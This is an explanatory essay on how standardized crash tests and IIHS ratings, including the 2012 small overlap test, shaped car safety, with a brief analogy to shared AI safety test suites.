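# Standardized crash tests, the 2012 small overlap test, and what they imply for shared AI safety test suites

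## How a crash test becomes a rating buyers can compare

A crash test measures crashworthiness, which is how well a vehicle protects its occupants in a crash. A laboratory runs a new car into a barrier with instrumented dummies in the seats and estimates from the wreck what would have happened to people inside. Since 1979, several organizations have published crash test results so that buyers can compare cars, and manufacturers have designed cars to do well in the tests. In 2012 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US organization that auto insurers fund, added a frontal test in which only the outer quarter of the car's front hits the barrier. Most of the first cars it tested did badly, which the details of the older tests help explain.

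### Legal minimums and published ratings

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety agency, sets the legal minimum for frontal crashes in the United States through Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard 208 (FMVSS 208). Under NHTSA's *Standard No. 208; Occupant crash protection* (2016), a car with belted dummies in both front seats hits a fixed rigid barrier head-on at any speed up to 30 mph, or up to 35 mph if the manufacturer certifies the car under certain later provisions. Another test, at 20 to 25 mph, leaves the dummies unbelted. The forces and accelerations in the dummies have to stay below set limits. The result is pass or fail, with no credit for passing by a wide margin.

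Ratings show buyers how cars that meet the legal safety standards differ in crash performance. NHTSA started the first large rating program, the New Car Assessment Program (NCAP), in 1979. In its frontal test, according to the trade magazine Work Truck, the full width of a car's front hits a rigid barrier at 35 mph. A bad result hurts the manufacturer's reputation somewhat and perhaps reduces sales, but the car stays on the market.

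Independent programs followed. IIHS began its own evaluations in 1995, according to its *About our tests*, and grades cars good, acceptable, marginal or poor. Euro NCAP has published star ratings in Europe since 1997. It gives zero stars to a car that meets the legal standards but lacks critical modern safety features.

### Where the energy goes

A car's kinetic energy is ½*mv*², where *m* is its mass and *v* its speed, so small differences in speed between these tests mean large differences in energy. Going from 30 to 35 mph adds 36 percent, since (35/30)² is 1.36, and going from 35 to 40 mph adds another 31 percent.

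| Test | Speed | Barrier | Share of front struck | Energy of a 1,500 kg car |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FMVSS 208, belted (30 mph version) | 30 mph | Rigid | 100% | 135 kJ |
| US NCAP frontal | 35 mph | Rigid | 100% | 184 kJ |
| IIHS moderate overlap | 40 mph | Deformable face | 40% | 240 kJ |

The car has roughly a tenth of a second to get rid of that energy, and designers want the metal ahead of the occupants to absorb it. Most of it is absorbed by the frame rails, two lengthwise beams in the front of the car that crumple as the barrier pushes them back. The safety cage sits behind the rails. It is the shell of pillars, floor and roof around the seats, closed at the front by the firewall between engine and footwell. The cage should keep its shape. If it doesn't, structure moves into the space where people sit, which is called intrusion. The occupants are still moving when the cabin stops,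 so the restraints (seat belts and airbags) have to slow them over the short distance available inside.

The front end and the cage have to suit each other. In their IIHS study *Frontal Offset Deformable Barrier Crash Testing and Its Effect on Vehicle Stiffness*, Nolan and Lund point out that if the cage is weaker than the front end, it gives way before the front has absorbed all the energy it could. The remedy in that case is to make the front softer and the cage stiffer, rather than to strengthen both.

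A crash is harder to design for when the barrier strikes less of the car's width. A full-width barrier loads both frame rails, while a barrier that covers 40 percent of the front, on the driver's side, loads mainly one. The IIHS test involves about 3.3 times as much energy per centimeter of width struck as the NCAP test, based on dividing the energies in the table by the share of the front struck, though the IIHS barrier's deformable face absorbs part of that energy.

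A rough calculation shows why a car could do well against a flat wall and still collapse in an offset test. Nolan and Lund model the front of a car as a spring of stiffness *K*, so that ½*mv*² = ½*Kx*², where *x* is the depth of crush. For the 1999 Chevrolet Malibu they list a mass of 1,500 kg, a stiffness of 723 kN per meter (estimated from its NCAP test) and 126 cm between front bumper and firewall. At 35 mph against a full-width barrier, the formula gives 71 cm of crush, well within that space. If only 40 percent of the front hits the barrier and, as a crude assumption, supplies 40 percent of the stiffness, the crush at 40 mph is 129 cm. That is slightly more than the space available, much of which the engine already fills. The real Malibu earned an acceptable structural rating, so the calculation overestimates the crush. It leaves out the energy that the barrier face absorbs, and real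 fronts often stiffen as the crush gets close to the cabin.

When even less of the car's front is hit, the rails may absorb very little of the impact. Claims Journal (2012) reported that small overlap crashes put force on a car's outer edges, which crush-zone structures protect poorly, so the force goes directly into the front wheel, suspension and firewall.

### One test from start to finish

IIHS began its ratings with the moderate overlap test, and it has published every step from collision to grade. A test's protocol is the published document that sets its speed, barrier, dummy, measurements and scoring, though IIHS spreads its own over several documents. *Moderate Overlap Frontal Crashworthiness Evaluation Crash Test Protocol* (2021) specifies a 145-tonne barrier of steel and reinforced concrete with a crushable honeycomb face one meter wide. The honeycomb stands in for an oncoming car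 and, according to Nolan and Lund, is meant to start the pattern of deformation seen when two cars collide with half their fronts overlapping.

Before the crash, technicians remove as much variation as they can. They replace the gasoline with a dyed solvent to make leaks visible, and they disable automatic braking and other crash-avoidance features. They keep the car and dummy at 20 to 22.2 degrees Celsius for at least 16 hours. With its test equipment aboard, the car must weigh 100 to 175 kg more than it would as delivered by the dealer with full tanks. On most cars, the technicians also pull the seat belt all the way out and let it retract four times.

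The dummy in the driver's seat is a Hybrid III, built to the size of an average man. Grease paint on its head, knees and shins marks whatever they hit. Since 2022, a smaller dummy has also sat behind the driver. A propulsion system accelerates the car to 40 mph over about 54 meters, at an average of 0.3 g, and releases it 25 cm before the barrier. The speed must be within 1 km/h of the target, and the overlap within one percentage point. Six cameras film the crash at 500 frames per second while the driver dummy's recorder samples its sensors 10,000 times a second.

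IIHS's *Moderate Overlap Frontal Crashworthiness Evaluation Guidelines for Rating Injury Measures* (2014) list 32 such measurements, from the head down to the feet. The best known summary of them is the head injury criterion, or HIC:

$$\text{HIC} = \max_{t_1,\,t_2}\left[\frac{1}{t_2-t_1}\int_{t_1}^{t_2} a(t)\,dt\right]^{2.5}(t_2-t_1)$$

Here *a* is the acceleration of the dummy's head in multiples of gravity, time is in seconds, and the window from *t*₁ to *t*₂ can last at most 15 milliseconds. Because of the exponent, doubling the acceleration multiplies the score by more than five. A head at a steady 74 g for 15 milliseconds scores about 700. IIHS sets the boundary between acceptable and marginal at 700, which it estimates corresponds to a 5 percent risk of severe injury. The boundary between good and acceptable is 560, and scores above 840 are poor. Since the federal airbag rule allows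 scores up to 700, a car can meet the legal limit for head injury and still fall short of the top grade. The worst reading in a body region sets the grade for that region, so an excellent reading for chest acceleration cannot make up for a poor one for breastbone compression.

Low readings from the dummy don't prove that a car is safe, however. The test uses one dummy of one size in one position, and a shorter driver who sits closer to the wheel may fare much worse if the cabin collapses. For this reason, IIHS's *Moderate Overlap Frontal Crashworthiness Evaluation Guidelines for Rating Structural Performance* (2017) treat intrusion as a predictor of injury even when the dummy's readings are low. Technicians record the positions of seven points inside the car before and after the crash: four in the footwell, one on the brake pedal and two on the lower instrument panel. They also measure how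 far the door opening has shortened. The structural grade generally follows the band that most of these measurements fall into, but it is typically no more than one level above the worst of them. An examiner can lower the grade by another level for something the measurements don't capture, such as a footwell that has folded around the dummy's feet.

Evaluators grade the restraints mostly from film of the crash. Ideally, the dummy moves straight forward into a fully inflated airbag and then straight back into the seat. IIHS's *Moderate Overlap Crashworthiness Evaluation 2.0 Rating Guidelines* (2024) assign three demerits if most of the dummy's head passes through the plane of the side window, and ten, enough for a poor grade, if a door opens or the front airbag fires late.

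The last step is to combine the component grades into the overall rating that buyers see, which is one of four words. Under IIHS's *Moderate Overlap Frontal Crashworthiness Evaluation Weighting Principles for Vehicle Ratings* (2006), every vehicle starts with a good overall rating, and the grades for structure, restraints, head and neck, chest and each leg can only lower it.

### What a fixed protocol gives buyers and designers

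That one-word rating is comparable across cars because nearly everything except the car stays the same. The crash energy differs by only about 6 percent between the slowest and fastest permitted runs. When two tests of the same model give different intrusion measurements, IIHS averages them. If the two results for a measurement fall in different grade bands, IIHS uses the worse one, because the disagreement may be a sign of an unstable design.

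The barrier does not move, so the severity of the crash depends on the car's own weight. Ratings can therefore be compared only among vehicles of similar weight, according to IIHS's *Moderate overlap front*. If a small car and a pickup collided, the car's driver might not do as well as the pickup's, even if both vehicles had good ratings.

The same precision gives a designer an exact target. IIHS posts current and past versions of its protocols online (*Test protocols and technical information*). The 2000 and 2021 versions of its *Offset Barrier Crash Test Protocol* both set the speed at 40 mph and the overlap at 40 percent. Throughout those two decades, engineers knew the speed, which part of the car would be hit and the size of the dummy. The 2021 version even specifies the measuring points on the instrument panel, 15 cm to either side of the steering column and 45 cm above the floor. Manufacturers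 can also run the test themselves, and IIHS has a provision for them to submit the results. FMVSS 208 gives a less exact target because it applies at every speed up to its limit and, for some vehicles, at every angle up to 30 degrees. A car that performs well only at one speed and angle would not comply.

None of this is cheating. A manufacturer that builds a stronger safety cage to earn a good grade has probably helped people in many crashes that look nothing like the test. But a manufacturer could instead reinforce only the part of the front that the barrier hits, and the car might get the same grade. Telling the two apart takes other evidence, such as records of real crashes or a test with the barrier in a different place.

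People who evaluate AI systems use a similar instrument, the safety test suite, which is a fixed set of prompts or tasks with scoring rules for comparing how safely AI models behave. The prompts correspond roughly to the barrier and the scoring rules to the injury limits. If developers all build their models to score well on one suite, the models may become safer in general or mainly on the items in the suite, and they could all share a weakness that no item tests. Cars have had shared crash tests for more than four decades. The questions are how those tests affected safety on the road, what the 2012 test exposed, and how much of that experience applies to AI.

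## Rating records and buyer studies: what common tests achieved

Ratings are the most direct record of how manufacturers responded to shared crash tests. When IIHS began its moderate overlap test in 1995, about half of vehicles earned marginal or poor ratings, and poor ratings outnumbered good ones. Since the 2013 model year, nearly every vehicle has earned a good rating, according to IIHS's *Who we are*.

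### Counting the grades

Nolan and Lund list the structural grade (one component of the overall rating) of 120 vehicles, so results for the early years can be counted model by model. The table includes only the cars, not the vans, pickups and SUVs.

| Model year | Good | Acceptable | Marginal | Poor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1995 | 2 | 5 | 3 | 4 |
| 1996 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1997 | 4 | 8 | 3 | 2 |
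| 1998 | 2 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| 1999 | 2 | 9 | 4 | 1 |
| 2000 | 9 | 4 | 2 | 0 |

After 1997 only one tested car was rated poor for structure, but good structure ratings did not become common until 2000. The counts are small and uneven, partly because IIHS tested a different mix of models each year. Three of the four cars with good structures in 1997 were a BMW, a Lexus and a Mercedes, and no small car earned a good frontal rating that year. IIHS reported that almost every small car did by March 2005.

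Ratings rose faster in the side test that IIHS introduced in 2003, in which a 3,300-pound barrier shaped like the front of an SUV or pickup hits the driver's side at 31 mph. Only two of the first 12 small SUVs earned good ratings, according to Work Truck's *Compact SUVs Perform Poorly In Side Impact Tests* (2003). About one in five of all the vehicles IIHS tested at the beginning earned good ratings, and about one in three did over the first two years. The share had reached 78 percent by January 2011, according to The Truth About Cars' *IIHS Documents Link Between Side Crash Results, Fatalities* (2011), and about 90 percent by the 2012 model year, according to Schumacher, Teoh and Nolan's *Lives saved through the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety’s crashworthiness ratings program* (2026). By the time IIHS was preparing a harder side test, it reported that 99 percent of vehicles were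 rated good and the rest acceptable.

Those are shares of models, and the cars on the road changed more slowly. The Highway Loss Data Institute (HLDI), an IIHS affiliate, matched ratings to vehicle registrations in *IIHS crashworthiness evaluation programs and the U.S. vehicle fleet* (2019). In 2012 about 65 percent of registered vehicles had a moderate overlap rating of any kind, and only 36 percent had a side rating. The rest were mostly too old, or were models IIHS had not tested.

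HLDI also found that less than 1 percent of the side-rated vehicles on the road in 2003 had a good rating, compared with one in five models. Part of the gap comes from optional equipment. IIHS first tested a model without its optional side airbags, and the manufacturer could then pay for a second test vehicle that had them. The 2005 Toyota RAV4 was rated poor without the airbags and good with them, but only 34 percent of buyers ordered them. HLDI therefore counted the lower rating, which somewhat understates the improvement. However, a buyer who had read about the RAV4's good rating may well have bought one without the airbags.

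### Buyers and manufacturers

Ratings can work by leading buyers to choose better-rated cars, or by leading manufacturers to redesign cars because they expect buyers to check the ratings. Jack Gillis, who worked on the original US NCAP, recalled in Consumer Federation of America's *New Government Auto Safety Ratings Will Bring About Safer Vehicles* (2015) that the program's founders expected consumers to "vote with their dollars" and so put pressure on car companies.

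Buyers' reports about themselves are mixed. *Consumer Survey about Vehicle Choice* (McCartt and Wells, 2010) reports on telephone interviews with 928 licensed drivers. When interviewers read out a list of factors, 86 percent called safety very important, but when asked openly what they would look for in a new vehicle, 21 percent mentioned safety and 43 percent fuel economy. More than three-quarters had seen crash test or rating information, but only 30 percent said they knew who produced it, and about a quarter of those named IIHS. Only 14 percent could give their own vehicle's rating. Drivers probably described themselves too favorably in answers like these, since 72 percent in the same survey said they drove better than average.

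Buyers reported more interest in safety ratings than dealers saw. *New Government 5-Star Safety Ratings* (2009), by NHTSA and Kelley Blue Book, reports an online survey of 774 likely car buyers and 206 dealers. Of the buyers who knew the government's star ratings, 44 percent said they had at some point decided against a car because its rating was low, but 81 percent of dealers said they lost no more than two sales a year for that reason. Both can be true if buyers rule out cars before they visit a showroom. The buyers surveyed were also probably more interested in research than most, because they were recruited through a pop-up advertisement on a car-pricing website.

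Sales figures are better evidence than stated intentions. The Volvo S60 earned one of the two good ratings in the first small overlap results. *Survey of Volvo Dealers about Effects of Small Overlap Frontal Crash Test* (Cicchino, 2012) reports interviews with managers at 206 of the 314 US Volvo dealerships. The 158 dealers who supplied figures sold 267 S60s in the week before the announcement and 376 in the week after, a rise of 41 percent. Their sales of all Volvos rose 18 percent.

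However, sales were slow in the week before the announcement. Among the 156 dealers who gave figures for all four weeks, S60 sales in the week after were only 16 percent higher than two weeks before the announcement week, and total Volvo sales were 10 percent lower. S60 sales probably did rise, but by less than 41 percent, and the rise in total Volvo sales may be ordinary variation. The results had also received unusual publicity, with 2,550 broadcasts in the United States.

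A second survey, *Effects of small overlap frontal crash test results on vehicle sales* (Cicchino, 2013), had a comparison group. It covered 275 Subaru and 275 Jeep dealerships after IIHS tested small SUVs. Sales of the well-rated Subaru Forester rose 14 percent from the week before the announcement to the week after, while sales of the poor-rated Jeep Patriot fell 2 percent. The good rating seems to have attracted more buyers than the poor rating drove away. However, Subaru and Jeep customers differ in other ways, and this survey also compared only single weeks.

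Duong and Scott (2025), in *Do Weight-Neutral Safety Ratings Curb the Vehicle Arms Race?*, had a better way to separate the effect of a rating from the appeal of a good car. IIHS gives a Top Safety Pick award to vehicles that do well across several tests, and it revises the grades required for the award in most years. A car can therefore win the award one year and miss it the next with exactly the same grades. Using registrations of new vehicles in Texas from 2014 to 2019, Duong and Scott estimated this equation:

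$$\log q_{cjt} = \beta\,T_{jt} + R_{jt}\Gamma + \phi_j + \lambda_{cmt} + \varepsilon_{cjt}$$

*q* is the number of vehicles of model *j* and model year *t* sold in metropolitan area *c*. *T* is 1 if the model holds the award and 0 otherwise. *R* is the model's grades in eight separate tests, and Γ is the effects of those grades on sales. φ accounts for anything constant about a model, λ accounts for anything that affects one make in one area in one year, and ε is the unexplained remainder. β measures the effect of the award itself with the other factors held fixed.

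The award raised demand for a model by about 11 percent, enough to raise a market share from 0.6 percent to roughly 0.66 percent. Duong and Scott found no significant effect when they applied earlier years' award criteria to the same cars, as one would expect if buyers were responding to the current award. The 11 percent includes the effect of advertising, since dealers and manufacturers promote the award.

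An 11 percent gain in sales is worth a manufacturer's effort, but buyers' choices alone could not have produced the rating trends. If every buyer in 1995 had switched to a car with a good rating, the share of *models* with good ratings would have stayed the same until manufacturers redesigned or dropped the others. Nolan and Lund found 16 models whose structural grade changed after a redesign, and 14 of them improved. For side crashes, manufacturers strengthened structures and added head-protecting airbags before a federal rule all but required the airbags.

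Adrian Lund, then IIHS president, said in the institute's *Subaru, Volvo dealers report sales boost from good crash test ratings* (2013) that automakers made improvements "because they know consumers are paying attention." That belief can be enough to make manufacturers build for the test, even if they overestimate how closely buyers follow ratings. Test results can also lead to repairs without pressure from buyers. CNN Money (2003) reported that after a Toyota Sienna leaked fuel in an IIHS crash test, Toyota found a fault in how it made the tank and recalled the affected models.

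IIHS's contribution to the improvement is hard to separate from that of regulators, who were pushing in the same direction. Schumacher and colleagues recount that NHTSA proposed tougher side-impact requirements in 2004, adopted them in 2007 and gave manufacturers until the 2015 model year to comply fully. Most models had good side ratings well before then, which suggests that the ratings sped up the improvement, but manufacturers knew for nearly all of that time that the rule was coming.

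### Did the offset test make cars too stiff?

Some engineers worried that manufacturers would improve their offset test ratings by stiffening the whole front of a car to protect its cabin, which might endanger people in other cars. When two cars collide, they push on each other with equal force, so the softer front crushes first. Nolan and Lund addressed this criticism, which they attribute to a 1999 paper by R. Zobel.

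Nolan and Lund had NCAP results for 80 of their 120 vehicles and used them to make two estimates of front-end stiffness. They solved the spring formula for stiffness, and they also fitted a quarter of a cosine wave to the car's falling speed during the crash. Neither estimate had a significant relationship with the structural grade, even after they controlled for mass and front-end length. For example, the 1995 Chevrolet Lumina earned a good grade with a stiffness of 536 kN per meter, while the 1995 Chrysler Cirrus earned a poor one with 940 kN per meter. Vehicles with longer front ends tended to do better.

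Nolan and Lund then examined eight models whose grade had changed by two or more steps after a redesign. Seven of them had improved. They plotted each car's deceleration against its depth of crush, before and after the redesign. The improved cars showed no sign of extra stiffness in the first half meter of their own crush. Where stiffness increased, it did so late, as the crush approached the cabin.

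The Cadillac Seville's rating rose from poor to good between 1997 and 2000. The curves for the old and new models were similar until the combined crush of car and barrier exceeded a meter, yet footwell intrusion fell from 37 to 17 cm. The redesigned Honda Odyssey crushed 7 cm more than the old one but had 16 cm less intrusion. Toyota replaced the Previa, a van with a very short front, with the Sienna, which was about a third less stiff and had 10 cm of footwell intrusion, down from 29 cm in the Previa.

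This answers only part of the criticism. Nolan and Lund accept that NCAP may be a poor source for the stiffness figures, since a full-width crash barely tests the cabin's strength. They also found that cars whose cabins had collapsed needed more stiffness overall. Their own table also partly supports the critics. Nine of the models that improved have an NCAP stiffness figure from both before and after the redesign, and by the spring formula, stiffness rose in six of them, by between 5 percent (Volkswagen Passat) and 77 percent (Subaru Legacy). So manufacturers could earn a better grade without stiffening the front, but many stiffened it anyway. IIHS, whose test the critics were attacking, paid for the study and employed both authors.

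### Why a high score can stop being informative

Nolan and Lund's measurements suggest that manufacturers made real structural improvements. But they all come from the offset and full-width tests, so they can't show how the same cars would do if the barrier missed the frame rails. Some of the rise in scores may therefore reflect only a better fit to those tests.

High scores also make a test less useful for comparing cars. A test is saturated when nearly every product gets the top score. If a buyer picks two cars at random from the 14 that IIHS tested in 1995, there is a 78 percent chance that their structural grades differ. On the original side test, where eventually 99 percent of vehicles were rated good and the rest acceptable, that chance is about 2 percent.

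Ratings also rose in the government's NCAP, which awards up to five stars. The consumer group Public Citizen pointed out that the share of tested vehicles with four or five stars for the driver in the frontal test rose from 30 percent in the 1979 model year to 88 percent in 2003. In *Vehicle Safety* (2005), GAO, Congress's auditing agency, concluded that the program had helped make vehicles safer but now gave manufacturers little incentive to improve further and showed buyers few differences between cars. By 2019, 98 percent of tested vehicles had four or five stars for crashworthiness, according to FairWarning's *Star safety ratings, long helpful to car buyers, now languish* (2019).

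A test that nearly all cars pass still has some use, because it can reveal when a redesign makes a car worse. The Nissan Quest minivan's structural grade fell from acceptable to poor when Nissan added a second sliding door for 1999 and the door structure buckled in the crash test. Nissan's next redesign did far better, according to CNN Money. Buyers would have had little chance of noticing either change without a published test.

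A saturated test cannot rank the cars at the top. By 2012 a buyer comparing two new sedans would usually have found good moderate overlap ratings for both. One might have protected its driver much better in a crash the test did not cover, but the buyer could not have learned this from the rating, and the manufacturer of the weaker car could not have raised its rating by fixing the weakness.

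## Crash investigations: serious injuries in cars with top ratings

Once nearly every new car had a good rating, researchers had to look at real crashes to find the remaining weaknesses. In 2009, Brumbelow and Zuby of IIHS reported on crashes that seriously injured or killed people in cars with good frontal ratings. In about a quarter of the cases, the car had hit something with only the outer edge of its front, outside the frame rails. No US safety standard or published rating covered these small overlap crashes.

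### Starting from the failures

Brumbelow and Zuby used the Crashworthiness Data System, a national sample of police-reported crashes that NHTSA has investigated in detail since 1979. Its files include photographs, measurements of damage and intrusion, and lists of injuries, each with the part of the car that probably caused it.

*Full Frontal Crashes* (Zuby, 2009) describes a study of 116 people who were seriously injured or killed in frontal crashes from 2000 to 2006. All were drivers or right front passengers wearing seat belts in vehicles with a good moderate overlap rating, and all but one of the vehicles also had four or five stars in NCAP. According to *The Incidence and Severity of Small Overlap Frontal Crashes in NASS-CDS* (Prasad, Dalmotas and German, 2015), an injury had to score at least 3 on the six-point Abbreviated Injury Scale, and the study excluded people whose only such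 injuries were to their arms or legs.

These filters ruled out well-known explanations for the injuries, such as an unbelted driver or a car that tested badly. Brumbelow and Zuby then sorted the remaining cases by damage pattern.

| Crash type | Share of cases | What the files showed |
|---|---|---|
| Small overlap | 24% | Often heavy intrusion |
| Moderate overlap | 24% | Heavy intrusion in about half, at much higher speeds than in the IIHS test |
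| Center of the front into a tree, post or pole | 19% | Little intrusion in all but two cases |
| Underride (the car slides beneath a taller vehicle) | 12% | Half of the 14 cases fatal |
| Full width | 6% | No deaths, little or no intrusion |

Some crashes were too extreme for any practical test to address. In one, a car went off an open drawbridge.

The researchers also judged whether each person's injuries came mainly from intrusion, the restraints or a personal factor such as age or weight. Small overlap crashes, which typically involve 20 percent or less of the car's front, made up 43 percent of the crashes with a lot of intrusion, more than any other type. In the types of crash that existing tests covered, the cars had mostly performed as designed. Full-width crashes were rare in the sample, and Zuby thinks they would have been much more common 20 or 30 years earlier.

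In the files, a second group of people, as large as the small overlap group, was hurt without substantial intrusion, by the force of the restraints or by hitting the interior. Brumbelow and Zuby were unsure what kind of crash test would help these people. IIHS may have chosen to work on small overlap partly because a new barrier test could plausibly fix the small overlap problem.

The same method would work for other products that do well in tests, as long as someone keeps detailed records of their failures in use. For AI systems, those records would have to come from incident reports.

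### What happens at the corner

In 2009, a second IIHS team, Sherwood and colleagues, examined 21 small overlap crashes from the same database. They found three configurations, according to *Development of a Frontal Small Overlap Crashworthiness Evaluation Test* (2013). In the first, a car hits a fixed object such as a tree or pole. In the second, two vehicles traveling in opposite directions clip each other's front corners. The third is similar, but the other vehicle approaches at a slight angle.

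In all three, intrusion was the main cause of injury, and injuries were worse where intrusion was deeper. IIHS researchers later re-examined the 21 cases and found that 80 percent of the occupants' moderate or worse head injuries came from something on the outer side, such as the windshield pillar, the other vehicle or a tree. Leg injuries were also concentrated on the outer side; 91 percent of occupants had them on the left and 27 percent on the right. The percentages are rough because there were so few cases, but the pattern is what one would expect if the corner of the cabin collapses toward the driver.

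*Fatalities in Frontal Crashes Despite Seat Belts and Air Bags*, an NHTSA review by Bean, Kahane and colleagues (2009), describes a crash between a 2004 Dodge Neon and a 1997 Ford Escort of almost the same weight. Their left front corners met outside the frame rails, and each car rode over the other's front wheel and into its cabin. The Neon's airbags inflated, but its steering wheel moved 13 inches toward the driver, a 60-year-old who died of chest injuries. The Escort's 29-year-old driver survived with serious injuries to the lower legs. Neither car had done well in the IIHS offset test, but Bean and colleagues did not consider that a primary cause, because they had seen the same damage in corner crashes of the newest designs.

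### The government's review of 122 deaths

Bean and colleagues studied why people die in frontal crashes despite having seat belts and airbags, a broader problem than small overlap. NHTSA estimated that the two together cut the risk of dying in a frontal crash by 61 percent, yet about 4,835 people with both died in frontal crashes in 2007. The team looked at every such death in the Crashworthiness Data System through 2007 that involved a vehicle of model year 2000 or later.

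The study started with 139 cases and excluded 17, for example because the person had probably not worn a belt or had died of an illness just before the crash. For each remaining case, one of six reviewers wrote a summary that included the car's crash test results. The group discussed each case until they agreed on what had made the crash fatal. They called a factor primary if the person would probably have survived without it.

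The largest group was 49 deaths in exceedingly severe or freakish crashes. In one, a Ford Taurus with five stars and a good IIHS rating collided with a car going the wrong way on a highway, and the Taurus's speed changed by 59 mph. In another, an airborne snowmobile hit a Subaru. The next largest group was 29 deaths in corner or oblique impacts. Another 17 people died when their vehicles ran under the rear or side of a truck or other heavy vehicle. Another 15 who died were especially vulnerable because of age or illness, and 4 were in vehicles that hit a tree or pole with the center of the front. The other 8 deaths had various causes, such as an airbag that failed to inflate.

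Very few of the 122 crashes resembled a regulatory, NCAP or IIHS test, and those that did usually involved extreme speed, a frail occupant or underride. Bean and colleagues took this as good news about existing designs. They also stressed that the groupings were their own judgments. The judgment about which crashes were exceedingly severe matters most here, because corner and oblique impacts account for 24 percent of all the deaths but 40 percent when those crashes are excluded.

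### Why the estimates range from 4 to 48 percent

| Study | People counted | What counted as small overlap | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lindquist and colleagues | Deaths, Sweden | Frame rails not involved | 34% or 48% |
| Brumbelow and Zuby | Serious injuries and deaths, US, good-rated vehicles | Main force outside the rails | 24% |
| Bean and colleagues | Deaths, US, model year 2000 or later | Corner impact as main feature | 13% |
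| Prasad and colleagues | Serious injuries and deaths of drivers, US, model year 2000 or later | Damage like that in the IIHS small overlap test | 4–8% |

Much of the spread comes from different definitions. NHTSA's 24 percent covers both corner and oblique impacts, so it matches IIHS's 24 percent for small overlap only by coincidence. Of NHTSA's 29 cases, 13 were oblique crashes without a corner impact. The other 16 account for the 13 percent in the table.

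Even the width of an impact is open to interpretation, because damage may extend halfway across a car but be deep only at one edge. Bean and colleagues dealt with this by calculating an effective overlap:

$$E = 100 \times \min\left(\frac{w}{W},\ \frac{\operatorname{mean}(C_i^2)}{\max(C_i^2)}\right)$$

Here *w* is the width of the direct damage, *W* is the width of the front end, and *C*₁ to *C*₆ are the depths of crush at six points across it. The depths are squared because the energy absorbed is roughly proportional to the square of the crush. If half of a car's front has direct damage and the depths are 60, 30, 10, 0, 0 and 0 cm, the simple overlap is 50 percent but the effective overlap is 21 percent. By this measure and the investigators' damage codes, 18 of the 122 people died in crashes with corner damage on their own side of the vehicle.

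Lindquist's thesis, *Fatal car crash configurations and injury panorama*, argues that the standard damage code overstates how often a car's front structure is involved in a crash. Lindquist instead traced which parts of the structure had carried the load in 53 crashes that killed 61 people between October 2000 and September 2001, in an area with 40 percent of Sweden's population. Small overlap crashes were the most common type and accounted for 48 percent of the deaths among belted occupants. About a quarter of the deaths occurred in crashes comparable to existing barrier tests.

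IIHS and NHTSA both cite 34 percent from a 2004 paper by Lindquist and colleagues. IIHS describes it as a share of fatal frontal crashes, and NHTSA as a share of deaths among people wearing seat belts. The descriptions may differ because one leaves out people without belts, or because one applies a stricter definition. The paper covers a single year of deaths in part of one country, which is too little data to support a precise figure.

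The importance of small overlap crashes also depends on whether deaths or injuries are counted. Prasad and colleagues describe a German insurers' study in which 485 of 1,930 frontal collisions, or 25 percent, were small overlap. The researchers concluded that these crashes mattered little for deaths but a great deal for leg injuries. Brumbelow and Zuby, by contrast, left out people whose only serious injuries were to the limbs.

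The studies also covered different vehicles. NHTSA's team did not select cars by rating, and poor performance in crash tests contributed to 25 of its 122 cases. Limiting a study to good-rated cars could raise the small overlap share because those cars protect people better in other crashes. If 15 of 100 serious injuries happen in small overlap crashes and better design prevents 40 of the other 85, the share rises to 25 percent even though small overlap crashes are no more dangerous. Prasad and colleagues found little sign of this effect, however. They estimated the share at 5.2 to 9.3 percent for front occupants of vehicles of all model years, and 4.7 to 9.2 percent for those in newer vehicles with good ratings.

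That is far below 24 percent, even though both teams used the same database. Prasad and colleagues compared photographs and records of real crashes with the damage in 65 IIHS small overlap tests and counted only crashes that matched well or moderately. Brumbelow and Zuby counted any crash whose main force passed outside the rails, including crashes more violent than the later test. The lower figure better estimates how many injuries happen in crashes like the test, and the higher one better estimates how many happen in crashes that hit areas where cars lacked strong structure. Automakers funded Prasad's study and insurers fund IIHS, so both teams had sponsors with an interest in the matter.

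*Opportunities for Injury Reduction in US Frontal Crashes* (Samaha, Prasad and Nix, 2013) went further and argued that researchers had focused on the wrong crashes. In its analysis, corner impacts caused fewer serious and moderate injuries than any other type of frontal crash, and lower-speed full-width and offset crashes offered more room for improvement. The data included many older cars, but the argument doesn't depend on that, because a crash type can expose a real weakness in nearly every car and still account for a small part of all injuries.

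### Shares of injuries and risk per crash

The case studies agree that the cabin tends to give way when the force passes outside the frame rails. They also support a rough estimate that such crashes probably account for between 5% and 25% of serious injuries in the United States, depending on the definition. But Brumbelow and Zuby chose their cases because someone was badly hurt, so their files don't include the people who walked away from similar crashes, and we would need to know how many there were to calculate the risk per crash.

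Results on the risk are mixed in studies that include less harmful crashes. In a 1993 Swedish study reviewed by Prasad and colleagues, severe partial overlap crashes were 3 percent of frontal crashes but caused 14 percent of moderate or worse injuries, although severe crashes would be expected to cause more injuries. In the US data, about 2.0 percent of belted drivers had serious or fatal injuries when the damage was confined to the left third of the front, compared with 1.6 percent when it covered the full width. The left-third group includes many crashes with a wider overlap than the IIHS test.

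A fair comparison would also require crashes of equal severity. Investigators usually measure severity by the change in a vehicle's speed during the impact, which they estimate from the damage. *The Accuracy of Velocity Change Estimates in Small Overlap Frontal Crashes* (Sherwood, Zuby and colleagues, 2012) compared such estimates with accelerometer readings from 12 test crashes and found them 50 percent too low. The estimate for the Neon was 15 mph, so the true figure may have been closer to 30. Errors of this size make small overlap crashes seem too mild to explain the injuries they cause, which makes the cars look weaker than they are.

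The files also cannot show that a stronger corner would have saved any particular person. IIHS needed controlled crashes for that, and it ran them next.

### From the first crashes to the first ratings

The crashes in Brumbelow and Zuby's sample happened from 2000 to 2006. Their findings appeared in 2009, and the first small overlap ratings came out in 2012, six years after the latest crashes and 12 years after the earliest.

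Part of the delay was unavoidable, because investigators can study only cars that people have already bought and crashed. Bean and colleagues report that about 25 percent of the model year 2000 vehicles IIHS tested had good ratings, compared with almost 90 percent for 2007. Eligible cases must therefore have been scarce at first. Over seven years, the files yielded an average of only 17 people a year. After 2009, IIHS still had to choose a barrier and write a protocol, which it published in October 2012 as *Small Overlap Frontal Crashworthiness Evaluation Crash Test Protocol (Version I)*.

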